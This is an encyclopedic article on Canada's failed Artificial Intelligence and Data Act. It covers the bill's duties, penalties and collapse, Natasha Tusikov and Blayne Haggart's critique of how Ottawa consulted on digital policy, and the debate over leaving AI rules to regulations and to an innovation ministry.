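# Natasha Tusikov's critique of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

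## The bill, its end in 2025, and what Tusikov and Haggart wrote

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was Canada's first attempt at a general AI law. The federal government tabled it in June 2022 as the last of three parts of Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022. The other two parts would have replaced Canada's private-sector privacy law and set up a tribunal to hear privacy appeals. The bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Natasha Tusikov, who studies technology regulation at York University, criticised the way Ottawa made digital policy in those years, mostly in articles she wrote with Blayne Haggart, a political scientist at Brock University. They wrote very little about AIDA itself in those articles.

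### What AIDA would have required

Ottawa framed AIDA as a law on international and interprovincial trade, so it would have applied to private businesses that design, develop, supply or run AI systems in the course of that trade. *Canada’s Proposed Private Sector Artificial Intelligence Legislation Under Bill C-27*, by the law firm AHBL, quotes the bill's broad definition of an AI system. It covered any technology that uses machine learning or "another technique" to process data about human activities, at least partly autonomously, in order to generate content or make decisions, recommendations or predictions.

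The bill's main duties applied to high-impact systems, a class that cabinet would define later by regulation. A business would first have had to work out whether its system belonged to that class. If it did, the business would have had to set up measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of biased output and of harm to individuals, the only kind of harm the bill covered. It would also have had to monitor whether people followed the measures and whether the measures worked. The bill defined "biased output" as output that disadvantages someone, without justification, on a ground that Canadian human rights law prohibits, such as race or sex.

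The business also had to keep records describing, in general terms, its measures and its reasons for classifying the system as it did. Anyone who supplied or ran a high-impact system had to publish, on a public website, a plain-language description of its intended use, the kinds of output and the mitigation measures. If use of the system caused "material harm", or was likely to, the business had to notify the minister as soon as feasible. A separate duty on handling anonymised data applied whether or not a system was high-impact.

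In March 2023 the government published a guide to the bill, the *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, with an example of how several parties would share these duties. A university researcher who publishes a new model has none of them, because publication is not a commercial activity and a model alone is not a complete system. Firm A trains that model on its own data and sells a high-impact system built on it, so it has to test the system and give buyers documentation. Firm B runs the system in its own business, so it has to monitor the system and publish the description. If the system then causes harm, Firm B is liable only if it failed to meet its duties in running the system.

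Enforcement lay mostly with the minister of innovation, science and industry, who heads Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department that drafted AIDA. The minister could order a business to hand over records, pay for an audit, act on the audit's findings, or stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The minister could also designate a senior official as AI and Data Commissioner. The Commissioner would have had only the powers the minister delegated, which could include any of these but not the power to make regulations.

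The bill provided for three kinds of penalty:

- Administrative monetary penalties, which a regulator can impose without going to court. These could not begin until cabinet had made regulations setting the amounts.
- Fines for breaking the duties described above, after prosecution, of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was greater. A business could defend itself by showing that it had exercised due diligence.
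- Punishment for three new crimes: using personal information that one knows or believes to be unlawfully obtained to build or run an AI system, making a system available while knowing that it is likely to cause serious harm or being reckless about it, and making one available with intent to defraud the public. The last two required that the harm or loss actually occur. Companies faced fines of up to $25 million or 5% of global revenue, and individuals up to five years less a day in prison.

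These are large numbers, but the government did not plan to use them soon. In the companion document, it promised to devote the first years to education, guidelines and voluntary compliance. It also expected the first regulations to take two years after royal assent: six months of consultation, twelve of drafting, three of consultation on the draft, and three before the rules took effect. On that schedule, even if the bill had passed on the day the session ended, no rules for high-impact systems would have taken effect before 2027.

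The act did not cover federal government institutions. It also excluded any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the defence minister, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the Communications Security Establishment (the signals intelligence agency), and cabinet could add other federal or provincial bodies to that list. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) defended the exclusion in a package that its minister sent to the House of Commons industry committee. It argued that the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms already binds government more tightly than business, and that the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making already governs federal use of AI. It added that AIDA would still cover private companies that sell high-impact systems to police, courts or health authorities.

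That last point only partly closes the gap. Under AIDA, a vendor would have owed duties on a high-impact system it sold to a federal department, but a department that built the same system itself would have owed none. The Treasury Board directive is also a policy that the executive can rewrite without a vote in Parliament.

### How the bill stalled

François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, introduced Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022. The House of Commons began debating it at second reading, when members vote on a bill's principle, in November 2022 and sent it to committee on 24 April 2023. The Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022) records two votes that day, 205 to 109 and 203 to 112.

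Combining privacy and AI in one bill had already caused trouble. AIDA's inclusion in a privacy bill surprised many, according to Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)*. According to the computer-generated digest of the debate in openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), the Conservatives wanted AIDA rewritten and moved to its own bill, the Bloc Québécois also suggested a split, and the New Democrats asked for a separate vote on it. Outside Parliament, OpenMedia's *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package* called for the government to detach AIDA and redraft it. The government kept the parts together. Committees ordinarily work through a bill's clauses in order, so AIDA, in clause 39, would normally come up only after the whole of the privacy act and the tribunal. The Conservatives also opposed the tribunal because they wanted the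 Privacy Commissioner to levy fines directly.

The committee began its study on 26 September 2023, and at that first meeting Champagne told members that the government was contemplating amendments. Two days later the committee passed a motion to obtain the drafts. It received an overview on 3 October but no wording for AIDA until 28 November, the date that the law firm Fasken gives in *Bill C-27* (2023). By then the committee had held ten meetings on a bill whose AI provisions the minister intended to rework. (Members had agreed in October to wait for the AIDA text until their hearings turned to AI, so the delay was not all the minister's doing.)

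The amendments would have listed seven classes of high-impact system in a schedule, created duties for general-purpose systems such as chatbots, and moved investigative powers from the minister to the Commissioner. They would also have required a business running a high-impact system to shut it down after serious harm until it was fixed. In the covering letter, Champagne called the changes "substantial and interlinked" and urged the committee to pass AIDA without delay.

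In October 2023, Sébastien Lemire, a Bloc Québécois member of the committee, wondered whether it had the will or capacity to move quickly and whether the government still wanted the bill to pass, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. The committee held 34 meetings on Bill C-27 in all, the last on 26 September 2024.

Bill C-27 died when Parliament was prorogued, because prorogation, the formal ending of a parliamentary session, kills government bills that have not passed. The Parliament of Canada dates the end of the session to Monday, 6 January 2025, though accounts differ by a day. The bill was still in committee, and the committee had not considered it for more than three months. It still had to go through report stage, third reading and the Senate.

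In *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, Ana Brandusescu and Renée Sieber (2025), two geographers at McGill University, argue that a series of missed opportunities held the act up for so long that it died. The bill had been before Parliament for two and a half years by the time of prorogation. Prorogation may share some of the blame, because the New Democrats had backed sending the bill to committee and the Bloc supported its principles, so a longer session might have produced a majority for some amended version.

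Later events support Tusikov and Haggart. Mark Carney's government could have tabled AIDA again but chose not to. Durell, Emery and colleagues (2026), in *Canada’s ‘AI for All’ strategy chooses flexibility over rules*, read the federal strategy of June 2026 as confirmation that AIDA is not coming back and that no equivalent will follow soon. Privacy reform did return in Bill C-36, but the bill's full title, given in the Department of Justice Canada's Charter statement *Bill C-36* (2026), names a new privacy act and no AI act. Prorogation ended AIDA in January 2025, but it does not explain why the bill was still in committee by then or why nobody in government revived it.

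### Tusikov, Haggart and their texts

Tusikov is an associate professor in York University's Department of Social Science and a senior fellow at the Balsillie School of International Affairs in Waterloo, Ontario. Her research covers law, crime, technology and regulation, according to the university's *Social science professor discusses Canada’s AI strategy in Policy Options*. Her interests include regulatory theory and the private security industry. Haggart is a professor of political science at Brock University and a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank.

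In their main joint work, *The New Knowledge: Information, Data and the Remaking of Global Power* (2023), Tusikov and Haggart argue that control over knowledge, especially data and intellectual property, has become a central source of economic and political power, and that companies and states are gaining this power at the expense of individuals. They build on the political economist Susan Strange's idea of a "knowledge structure". They propose to "decommodify" knowledge, which means governing it for the people and communities who produce it instead of treating it as a good for sale.

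Their shorter writings that bear on AIDA, in order of date, are these:

- 2018: recommendations on what Canada could learn from Brazil, which consulted its public on the internet law that it adopted in 2014. They predate AIDA by four years.
- 2021: a critique of the federal consultation on online harms, which they thought defined both the problem and the remedies too narrowly. It also predates AIDA.
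- August 2023: an article in The Conversation, an outlet for academics writing for general readers, about the government's record of consulting on digital policy. Haggart and Tusikov give Bill C-27 one sentence.
- November 2025: an article in Policy Options, a Canadian public policy magazine, on the government's 30-day "sprint" to renew its AI strategy and on Canada's dependence on American technology firms. It does not mention AIDA.
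- April and July 2026: two further articles in Policy Options, neither of which discusses AIDA by name.

Haggart and Tusikov wrote their August 2023 article in response to a different policy, a voluntary code of practice for generative AI on which ISED was then consulting selected experts. The article mentions Bill C-27 in a single sentence, as one that "academics have sharply critiqued for lacking effective consultation". They are reporting other people's criticism, which they evidently share, since the sentence comes in a passage on the government's bad habits in consulting the public. But they do not argue the point for C-27 or discuss the bill's contents, such as its duties, penalties, Commissioner or exclusion of government. They also do not name AIDA separately from the rest of the bill.

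Tusikov's only known direct criticism of AIDA is one co-written sentence about process. She is not known to have discussed the act at length in any op-ed, interview, committee brief, testimony or book chapter. Joint letters against the act also circulated, including OpenMedia's, but whether she signed any is unconfirmed.

Tusikov and Haggart's November 2025 article in Policy Options, published ten months after AIDA died, is the closest they later came to discussing the bill. In it, they complained that Ottawa was neglecting its central role as a regulator in its haste to push AI into government and the economy. They quoted with approval Bhagwant Sandhu, a retired federal director general, who had called anything short of real regulation "legislative neglect". The article does not show whether they regretted AIDA's failure or thought the bill too weak to be worth mentioning. They clearly wanted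 binding public regulation of AI, though, so their complaint about how Ottawa consulted on C-27 was not an argument for leaving AI unregulated.

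## Public consultation: what it requires and whether AIDA had it

Haggart and Tusikov's August 2023 article is mainly about how governments should make policy. They argue that when people neither understand a technology nor agree about it, a government should consult them openly before it settles on a policy. They thought Ottawa had got into the habit of deciding first and consulting afterwards.

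### The argument of the 2023 article

Haggart and Tusikov argue that through open consultation, a government can find weak ideas early and build enough agreement for a policy to last. Consultation can also teach people about technical questions that they would otherwise have to take on trust.

They also argue that a short, unadvertised consultation in the middle of summer will reach almost nobody except well-funded industry groups, and that an invitation list can leave out whole sets of interests. They apply both points to generative AI. In 2023, some engineers said they had created a new form of intelligence, while critics saw a pattern-matching machine that made errors and harmed the environment. Policymakers, the public and the experts themselves all understood the technology poorly, so invitation-only talks were the wrong way to make policy on it.

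Haggart and Tusikov's conclusion depends only on the fact that people disagree about generative AI, which nobody disputes, and on a claim about who takes part in consultations, which can be checked against the record of actual consultations. They side with the critics of generative AI, but their conclusion does not require the critics to be right.

### Three consultations and a bill

Their earliest example is the national consultation on "digital and data transformation" that ISED ran in 2018. They criticize it for covering only the economic effects of data collection and leaving out the social effects and the government's own use of data.

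The second case is online harms. On 29 July 2021 the government published a discussion guide that laid out a legislative agenda instead of asking people about the problem and offering options. When an election was called a few weeks later, the government cancelled the round tables where officials would have answered questions, according to the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG) in *Government proposal to fight “online harms” presents dangers of its own*. It later withdrew the proposal and held round tables with people it had chosen.

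The third case is the voluntary code for generative AI. Haggart and Tusikov write that ISED apparently began consulting in early August 2023, that the news came out only on 11 August, and that the department confirmed it three days later, with a deadline of 14 September. ISED's *What We Heard*, by contrast, describes the consultation as open to the public and reports seven round tables, 24 written submissions and feedback from 92 groups and individuals. Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Canadian Guardrails for Generative AI (Code of Practice)* gives 16 August as the public consultation's opening date. "Unpublicized" is therefore a fair description of the first days, but less so of the month that followed. Their prediction about who would take part was more accurate. More than half the names on ISED's list of participants are companies, law firms or business associations, and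 only three submissions came from unaffiliated Canadians.

Haggart and Tusikov add Bill C-27 to this record without evidence of their own. Andrew Clement of the University of Toronto supplied some in December 2023, when he went through the list of 314 meetings on the bill that Champagne had sent to the committee. The Hill Times' *AI bill ‘democratically illegitimate’ and litigation ‘likely’ without proper consultations* gives his count:

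| Meetings with | Number |
|---|---|
| Business | 216 |
| Government officials | 39 |
| Academics | 28 |
| Civil society | 9 |
| Individuals | 6 |
| Doubtful cases | 15 |

The rows add up to 313, one short of his total. Business had 24 meetings for every one with civil society. The earliest meeting took place on 23 June 2022, a week after the government tabled the bill. Clement saw no ill intent in this and thought ISED had gone to the people it already dealt with.

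Business representatives agreed that consultation came only after the bill was introduced. Lowey (2024), in *Federal legislation to protect Canadians against AI harms could stifle innovation*, quotes Michael Fekete, a technology lawyer at Osler, as saying there were "certainly no consultations before AIDA was introduced". Colin McKay of Waabi, a self-driving vehicle company, complained that start-ups and individual researchers had not had a fair hearing either. His complaint is consistent with Haggart and Tusikov's warning, which was about well-funded industry groups, not business in general. AIDA had no public consultation of its own before tabling, and the meetings afterwards were mostly with business.

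### The Brazilian alternative

Haggart and Tusikov want the government to work in this order:

1. Define the problem. For AI, that includes explaining how the systems work, where they get their data, how reliable they are, and what benefits and risks they bring.
2. Ask the public about those benefits and risks.
3. Propose specific policies only after that.

Companies that operate the technology should not be the main ones setting the terms at any stage. On generative AI, Ottawa started with the last step by proposing a voluntary code. It did the same with AIDA, which Canadians first saw as a finished bill.

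The model is Brazil's Marco Civil da Internet, a 2014 law that sets out principles on privacy, freedom of expression and net neutrality. Affonso Souza (2017), in *Notes on the creation and impacts of Brazil’s Internet Bill of Rights*, calls it the result of the national government's first large-scale attempt to use the internet to bring more voices into law-making. In April and May 2018, Tusikov and Haggart interviewed people in Brazil who had coordinated the consultation and drafted the law. Tusikov argued for the model that September at Civic Tech's *Hacknight #159* (2018). Tusikov and Haggart (2018) made the full case a month later in *Implementing a National Data Strategy*, a policy brief for the Centre for International Governance Innovation.

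The Brazilian process grew out of protests in 2007 against a cybercrime bill with severe penalties for acts such as copying music from CDs. Ronaldo Lemos, an internet lawyer, proposed a law based on civil rights instead of criminal penalties, and President Lula took up the idea in 2009. The Ministry of Justice then asked a group of experts, including Lemos, to choose the main topics and explain them to the public.

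Two rounds of online consultation followed between October 2009 and May 2010. In the first, anyone could comment on the topics or suggest others, and participants could read and answer each other's comments. The ministry and the experts turned the results into a draft bill. In the second round, people could support or reword each article. The ministry also posted any comments it received privately. The interviewees said this put civil society groups on a more equal footing with the telecommunications industry.

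Tusikov and Haggart acknowledge the limits. Lobbying continued, and copyright holders supported net neutrality in return for having copyright removed from the bill. Edward Snowden's revelations about American spying on Brazil's president made the law much easier to pass. Some interviewees thought it had changed little.

Two further problems weaken the case. The evidence that Brazilians regard the law as legitimate comes from people who helped make it and so had reason to think well of it. The ministry also picked the experts who framed the questions, so the process began with an invited group. Tusikov and Haggart acknowledge this gatekeeping. Their own version would still begin with an invited group, but one made up of non-partisan academics and civil society experts, with no industry members. It differs from ISED's practice in whom it invites first and in letting everyone see and respond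 to the results.

### Whether consultation after tabling is enough

In its defence, the government said it was still consulting. The Hill Times reported that Ryan Turnbull, Champagne's parliamentary secretary, told the committee in February 2024 that ISED had held more than 300 meetings and that "two years' worth of consultations" on the regulations would follow. Champagne called the bill a "work in progress". The committee was also hearing witnesses in public and taking written briefs.

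This defence is partly right. The amendments of November 2023 addressed some of the critics' complaints, including the missing definition of a high-impact system, and much of AIDA's detail was still undecided. But House of Commons rules do not let a committee amend a bill beyond the scope and principle that members approved at second reading, and regulations cannot go beyond the powers in the act. A witness in 2024 could still argue about which systems belonged on the high-impact list, but it was probably too late to extend the act to federal departments or replace it with a different kind of law.

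Tim McSorley, the ICLMG's national coordinator, had met an ISED official about the bill in August 2022 but did not count that as consultation. "Consultation isn't putting out a bill and getting a reaction," he said. In the *Joint call for AIDA to be sent back*, civil society signatories said the committee's study was hasty and could not adequately replace consultation. They did not blame the committee, which had to study privacy and AI together. Tusikov and Haggart had similarly written in their 2018 brief that hearings by departments or parliamentary committees would not be enough on a subject that both citizens and policymakers understood poorly. They still wanted Parliament to have the final say.

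Yoshua Bengio, then scientific director of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, made the best case against starting again. On 5 February 2024 he told the committee that Canada urgently needed AI legislation and that Bill C-27 was moving in the right direction. He wanted regulations to strengthen it and some provisions to apply as soon as it passed, but he thought years without any law would do more harm than the bill's flaws. He warned that rejecting or delaying it "would be taking a terrible risk with the public's protection" (quoted in Lowey).

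Fekete replied that the urgency was unwarranted because no catastrophe had happened in the two years since AIDA was tabled. That is a weak answer, since two years without a catastrophe are little evidence about the risk from later systems. Jim Balsillie, the former co-chief executive of BlackBerry's maker, gave a better answer when he pointed to harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination in housing and employment, and argued that AIDA would not prevent them. Karadeglija (2024) reports in *First Nations, Jim Balsillie slam government over lack of consultation* that he had also told MPs the legislation was "anti-democratic".

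Bengio's fear came true in part, because Canada still has no general AI law. It is hard to blame consultation for that. Brazil's two rounds of consultation took about eight months, far less time than AIDA spent in Parliament, so a similar exercise before tabling would have added relatively little time. It might not have saved any either, since Brazil's law took almost four more years to pass after the second round.

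### The First Nations claim

Haggart and Tusikov treat consultation as part of good policymaking, while the Assembly of First Nations (2023), in *Bill C-27: The Digital Charter Act, 2023 and First Nations Rights*, treats it as a legal obligation. The Assembly, which advocates for more than 600 First Nations, relies on Article 19 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. That article requires states to consult Indigenous peoples through their own representative institutions, to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before adopting laws that may affect them. A federal statute requires the government to make Canadian law consistent with the Declaration.

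ISED had traced consultation on the bill back to the 2018 meetings, which involved almost 600 people and which Haggart and Tusikov thought too narrow. The Assembly had a different objection: "Stakeholders are not rights holders." Even an exact copy of the Brazilian process would not have met this objection, because that process used an open website rather than negotiation between nations.

The Assembly asked for nation-to-nation consultation and consent before the bill became law, and for a clause protecting First Nations rights in each of its three acts. It warned that litigation was likely without them. In February 2024, Champagne said he took the concerns "very seriously" and that his office would be in touch. The bill died before any court could rule. A challenge would have faced a serious obstacle in *Mikisew Cree First Nation v. Canada* (2018), where the Supreme Court held that the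 Crown's constitutional duty to consult does not apply to law-making. The 2021 statute on the UN Declaration might have given the Assembly another route. Chiefs raised the Declaration again in December 2025, in the Assembly of First Nations' *Support for a First Nations Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

### The 30-day sprint of October 2025

Ottawa's next large consultation on AI was open to everyone but short. From 1 to 31 October 2025, ISED ran an online survey to help renew the federal AI strategy. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, also appointed a task force. ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force* (2025) described the members as experts from industry, academia and civil society who would consult their own networks.

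Tusikov and Haggart wrote in Policy Options that there was "no way" a 30-day sprint could deliver sound ideas in the public interest. They called for a proper review of the political, economic, social and environmental consequences of digital technologies. Both signed an open letter dated 6 November, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025), along with 41 organisations and 121 other individuals. The signatories refused to take part and asked ISED to extend the deadline to 2 February 2026, rebalance the task force and rewrite a survey they considered biased.

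The letter adds slightly to Tusikov's short record on AIDA because its signatories, including her, called the consultation on that act "similarly flawed". However, she is not known to have written those words, and according to the letter, signatories may not agree on every point.

The turnout was larger than the 2023 argument might suggest. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports more than 11,300 respondents and 64,600 answers to 26 questions, making this the department's largest public consultation ever. About 83% answered as individuals, and 19% identified as business representatives. So a short consultation can reach well beyond industry if the government publicises it and lets anyone take part. Short deadlines are still unfair, as Scassa points out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, because they favour people with time and resources over small organisations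 and those with full workloads.

The invited half of the sprint looked more like the earlier cases. Taylor Owen, a task force member, wrote in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026) that only four of about thirty members focused on safety. According to Future of Good's *Canada's AI Task Force needs a Civil Society and Communities council*, critics called the group "industry-dominated", though it included a public-sector union and the First Nations Technology Council. Patriquin reported in *Carney's haste may make bad AI policy* that some members thought 30 days was too short.

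Gideon Christian, a law professor at the University of Calgary, boycotted the consultation because none of the 27 original members was Black. He writes in Policy Options (2025) that after he and others protested, the government added a Black student without substantive expertise in AI. Liberal MP Greg Fergus (2025) replied in the same magazine that the boycott was a mistake and asked why Christian would not mentor the new member instead. Fergus was answering Christian, but his preference for taking part also applies to Tusikov and Haggart's refusal. Christian had already tried taking part by writing to the committee on Bill C-27 about racial bias, "but to no avail".

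The boycotters set up their own People's Consultation on AI, which received 65 submissions, according to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026). ISED had 11,300 respondents. A survey answer and an organisation's brief are not equivalent, but the gap suggests that the boycott somewhat limited its supporters' reach.

ISED sorted the answers with survey software and four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had people check the output. It called the analysis thorough and unbiased, and said it took months less than older methods. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, ran the task force's 32 reports through two other AI tools and found that ISED's summary had played down disagreements, especially about how quickly and broadly to regulate. ISED had not said how many people held each view, so BetaKit's *We ran the numbers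 on Canada’s AI consultation* counted keywords, and found economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and harms in 34.6%. These counts are only a rough guide to opinion, because they show which subjects people raised but not what they thought of them.

Scassa credits ISED for publishing the raw answers and the expert reports, which made these criticisms possible. Publishing such material is part of what Tusikov and Haggart had admired in Brazil. But ISED published it months after the survey closed, so participants could not respond to one another, and it had fixed the eight themes in advance.

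Geist had been sceptical of the task force but judged its advice candid and useful, which counts against the claim that a sprint could not produce sound ideas. But the haste achieved little, because the government did not release the strategy until 4 June 2026, seven months after the survey closed and four months after the extension that the letter's signatories wanted would have ended. Ha (2026) reported on the strategy under the headline *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*.

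ISED's next consultation came closer to the order that Haggart and Tusikov recommend. In *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026), the department asked for views on five problems, such as how to identify AI-generated content and how to track serious incidents. Before tabling any bill on the subject, it published a discussion paper explaining the problems and gave the public two months to respond. The consultation opened on 23 July, again in the middle of summer.

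## Rules left to later regulations and to an innovation ministry

How Ottawa consulted mattered more because AIDA left so much undecided. Critics objected that the government was asking Parliament to approve a law whose content would come later, and, often together with this, that the department supplying the content also had the job of promoting the AI industry. These are separate faults, because Parliament can leave too much to an independent regulator, or it can write the rules in full and have them enforced by a ministry that promotes the industry.

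### What Tusikov and Haggart put their names to

Tusikov and Haggart made neither objection to AIDA in their own articles. Their 2023 article does not discuss delegated regulations, the binding rules that the executive makes after a statute passes. They come closest to the second objection when they warn against letting AI companies set the terms, but that passage is about industry's influence, not ISED's mandate.

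They did, however, both sign OpenMedia's *Joint letter of concern regarding the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* (2023), which contains both objections. Nineteen organisations and 26 individuals sent the letter to Champagne on 25 September 2023. The signatories argued that leaving most of the detail to regulations was "not facilitating agility but rather diminishing democratic accountability". They also called it "inappropriate for the regulation of AI to fall completely under the auspices of ISED". The letter does not name its drafters, so Tusikov endorsed these sentences but may not have written them. Teresa Scassa, Maroussia Lévesque and Renée Sieber also signed, and each developed one or both arguments at greater length elsewhere.

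Tusikov and Haggart also signed the April 2024 *Joint call for AIDA to be sent back*, but it is mainly about consultation and makes neither argument.

### What the bill left to regulations

Scassa (2023), in *Regulating AI in Canada*, went through the bill and listed what it left open. Scassa is a law professor at the University of Ottawa. Cabinet would have decided these matters by regulation:

- which systems were high-impact, and how a business should assess its own system
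- what a business had to do to reduce and monitor risks, and how it had to anonymise data
- when harm was "material" enough for a business to report it
- what qualifications an auditor needed
- nearly everything about administrative monetary penalties, including which breaches could lead to one, how large it could be, who could impose it and how a business could appeal

The minister would have made further regulations on record-keeping, public descriptions and notices of harm.

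Under the bill as tabled, a company selling résumé-screening software to employers across Canada would have had duties if its system was high-impact, but the criteria for "high-impact" were left to regulations that did not yet exist. Nine months later, the Government of Canada's companion document listed employment screening among the systems of interest to the government because of the risk of discrimination. This strongly suggested that the company's software would count as high-impact, but it had no legal force.

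On the government's timetable, a company would have seen draft rules about 18 months after royal assent, and the final rules would have taken effect about six months later. It could have started testing for bias earlier, since the bill defined biased output, but it would not have known which tests or records would satisfy the minister.

Under the amendments of November 2023, the company would have known on the day the bill passed that the act covered its product. One of the seven listed classes covered decisions about employment. Barry Sookman, a senior partner at the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, interpreted this class in his paper *Pulling the Plug on Federal AI Laws* (Macdonald-Laurier Institute, 2024) as covering everything from recruitment to termination, including résumé screening.

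Sookman found that regulations would have set all the key obligations, so anyone covered by the act would have had to wait for them to learn what to do. The act offered no principles to guide whoever wrote the regulations. He also thought the classes of AI systems were too broad because they had no threshold of harm. A low-risk job-matching tool could fall into the same class as a tool that rejects applicants. Cabinet would have had to consider certain factors before adding a class, but Sookman thought these would hardly restrict it.

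Signatories to the September 2023 letter had the opposite worry about the definition, that many systems below the high-impact threshold could escape regulation and together do serious harm. A list of classes would not have addressed that concern, because systems outside the list would still have been largely unregulated.

### Whether delegated rules keep up with technology

The government had a reasonable argument for using regulations, since cabinet can change them without a new act. In the companion document, it said that defining high-impact systems by regulation would allow for precision, consistency with foreign laws and updates as the technology advanced. The Logic's *Businesses warn Ottawa’s proposal for AI rules are too vague* quotes Dawson, a former ISED adviser on AI policy, in defence of "skeletal legislation". He pointed out that the European Union had written detailed requirements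 into its AI Act and was already having to adapt them for generative AI.

But Canada had to change its bill too. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after the government tabled AIDA. The power to define high-impact systems was evidently not enough to deal with it, because Champagne proposed adding new duties for general-purpose systems to the act itself. The EU made its changes and enacted its law in 2024.

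The two-year timetable weakens the argument further. Regulations are probably quicker to amend than a statute, but the first set still has to be written. Parliament could have avoided some of that delay by writing a first list and basic duties into the act and letting cabinet update them. The November 2023 amendments did this for the list but, on Sookman's reading, not for the duties.

Scassa warned that some of the regulations might never be written. Her example was Canada's anti-spam law. Twelve years after Parliament passed it, the right to sue under it was still not in effect because, by her account, the government had not drafted the regulations. She also disputed the government's use of the word "agile". Agile regulation, as she described it, depends on a regulator that experiments and learns, for example through "sandboxes" where companies test new products under supervision. AIDA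 moved rule-making from Parliament to the executive without creating such a regulator.

Even if the regulations were made quickly and well, the question of who had agreed to them would remain. Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau, in *AI Regulation Should Not Be a Blank Cheque for Government*, called AIDA an incomplete legal framework because the government would fill its gaps with limited democratic oversight. Sookman called AIDA an affront to parliamentary sovereignty. Unlike the others, he wanted Canada to wait and follow its main trading partners. Scassa wanted the government to scrap AIDA and consult properly on AI regulation, and Tusikov and Haggart, who wanted binding public rules, are much closer to her position. Sookman (2023) had also asked whether AIDA failed to protect the public by exempting the government's own use of AI, so he did not oppose every extension of the law.

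The best defence of delegation is a 2023 Policy Options article, which argues that AIDA's structure was fairly ordinary. Canadian securities law contains some general prohibitions but leaves most of its standards to regulations or similar instruments, which authorities revise as new financial products appear. Competition law also relies on guidelines for much of its detail. The article concedes that AIDA had very little content compared with other such laws, and proposes a compulsory review every two to five years. It also warns that waiting for a better bill would let powerful companies consolidate their control of the market.

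This is a good answer to anyone who objects to delegation as such. It is a weaker defence of AIDA, because the article's examples rely on an agency that applies the law and can issue rules or guidelines, while AIDA provided only for a minister and an official who worked for the minister.

The critics' own argument about timing was weak. They said in their September 2023 letter that the government could take AIDA out of Bill C-27, improve it significantly and still have regulations in effect in 2025. Under ISED's timetable, that would have required royal assent by the end of 2023, barely three months after the letter. A redraft with the wide consultation they wanted would almost certainly have taken longer.

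### ISED's two jobs

The argument about ISED's conflict of interest has four premises:

1. ISED is responsible for helping the Canadian AI industry grow.
2. AIDA would also have made ISED responsible for preparing and enforcing the rules for that industry.
3. A department with both jobs will tend to favour the industry when they conflict, or the public will suspect that it does.
4. AIDA had no safeguard strong enough to prevent this.

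If all four are true, the public had good reason not to rely on AIDA's oversight.

The first premise is hard to dispute. ICLMG's *Key stakeholders call for withdrawal of controversial AI legislation* (2024) contrasts the $5.1 million that the government budgeted for the AI and Data Commissioner with $2 billion to stimulate the industry. The ratio of almost 400 to one exaggerates the imbalance, since subsidising an industry costs far more than paying officials to supervise it. The group also makes a fairer comparison with the Privacy Commissioner, who had about eight times the funding planned for the AI and Data Commissioner.

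The claim that the act left its rules to an innovation ministry is slightly inaccurate. Cabinet, not the innovation minister, would have made the most important regulations, including those defining high-impact systems. But the minister sponsored the act and would presumably have brought the regulations to cabinet, so Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) would still have had the most influence over them.

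The bill's text strongly supports the critics on the fourth premise. It described the Commissioner as "a senior official of the department" whose role was to assist the minister. Scassa notes that the Commissioner would have had no security of tenure, unlike federal commissioners with their own agencies and statutory powers. The minister could set up an advisory committee, but the bill did not set out who should sit on it, and the minister could choose whether to publish its advice. The 2023 amendments gave the Commissioner more powers but, as Sookman points out, no independence from ISED.

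The third premise is the least certain. The September 2023 letter quotes 2014 OECD guidance, which warns that making a regulator responsible for both promotion and regulation "can reduce the regulator's effectiveness in one or both". Brandusescu and Sieber go further. They call the conflict irreconcilable, expect promotion to take priority, and cite nuclear regulators as the main example. These are good reasons to be cautious, but they are not evidence of how ISED would have enforced AIDA, which never took effect. Most of ISED's meetings on the bill were with business, which shows whom the department listened to but not that it would have been lenient.

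In the companion document, the government defended putting the minister in charge by saying this would "ensure that policy and enforcement move together as the technology evolves". The Commissioner's office would be a centre of expertise, starting with education and assistance and taking on enforcement later. ISED knew the industry well, and a new agency would have needed time to hire people who did. But this is a better reason for ISED to advise a separate regulator than for ISED to be the regulator.

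Defenders can also reply that governments often combine promotion with regulation. The Policy Options article points out that competition and securities authorities also have to balance public protection with economic growth, and the Competition Bureau is part of ISED. However, the Commissioner of Competition has enforcement powers that come directly from statute, while under the original bill AIDA's Commissioner would have had only the powers the minister chose to delegate. The critics' case is therefore strongest if it rests on the Commissioner's dependence on the minister, because ISED's double role alone would not have made fair enforcement impossible.

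### Solomon's ministry and the Cohere agreement

In May 2025, Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister of artificial intelligence. BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation* reports that he set out four priorities the next month: scaling up the industry, driving adoption, building Canadians' trust in AI and securing Canada's sovereignty over it. Solomon said Bill C-27 was "not gone" but the government would have to re-examine it, starting with privacy and data. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Canada still has no meaningful AI regulation* quotes him as wanting to move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" (giving them too much weight).

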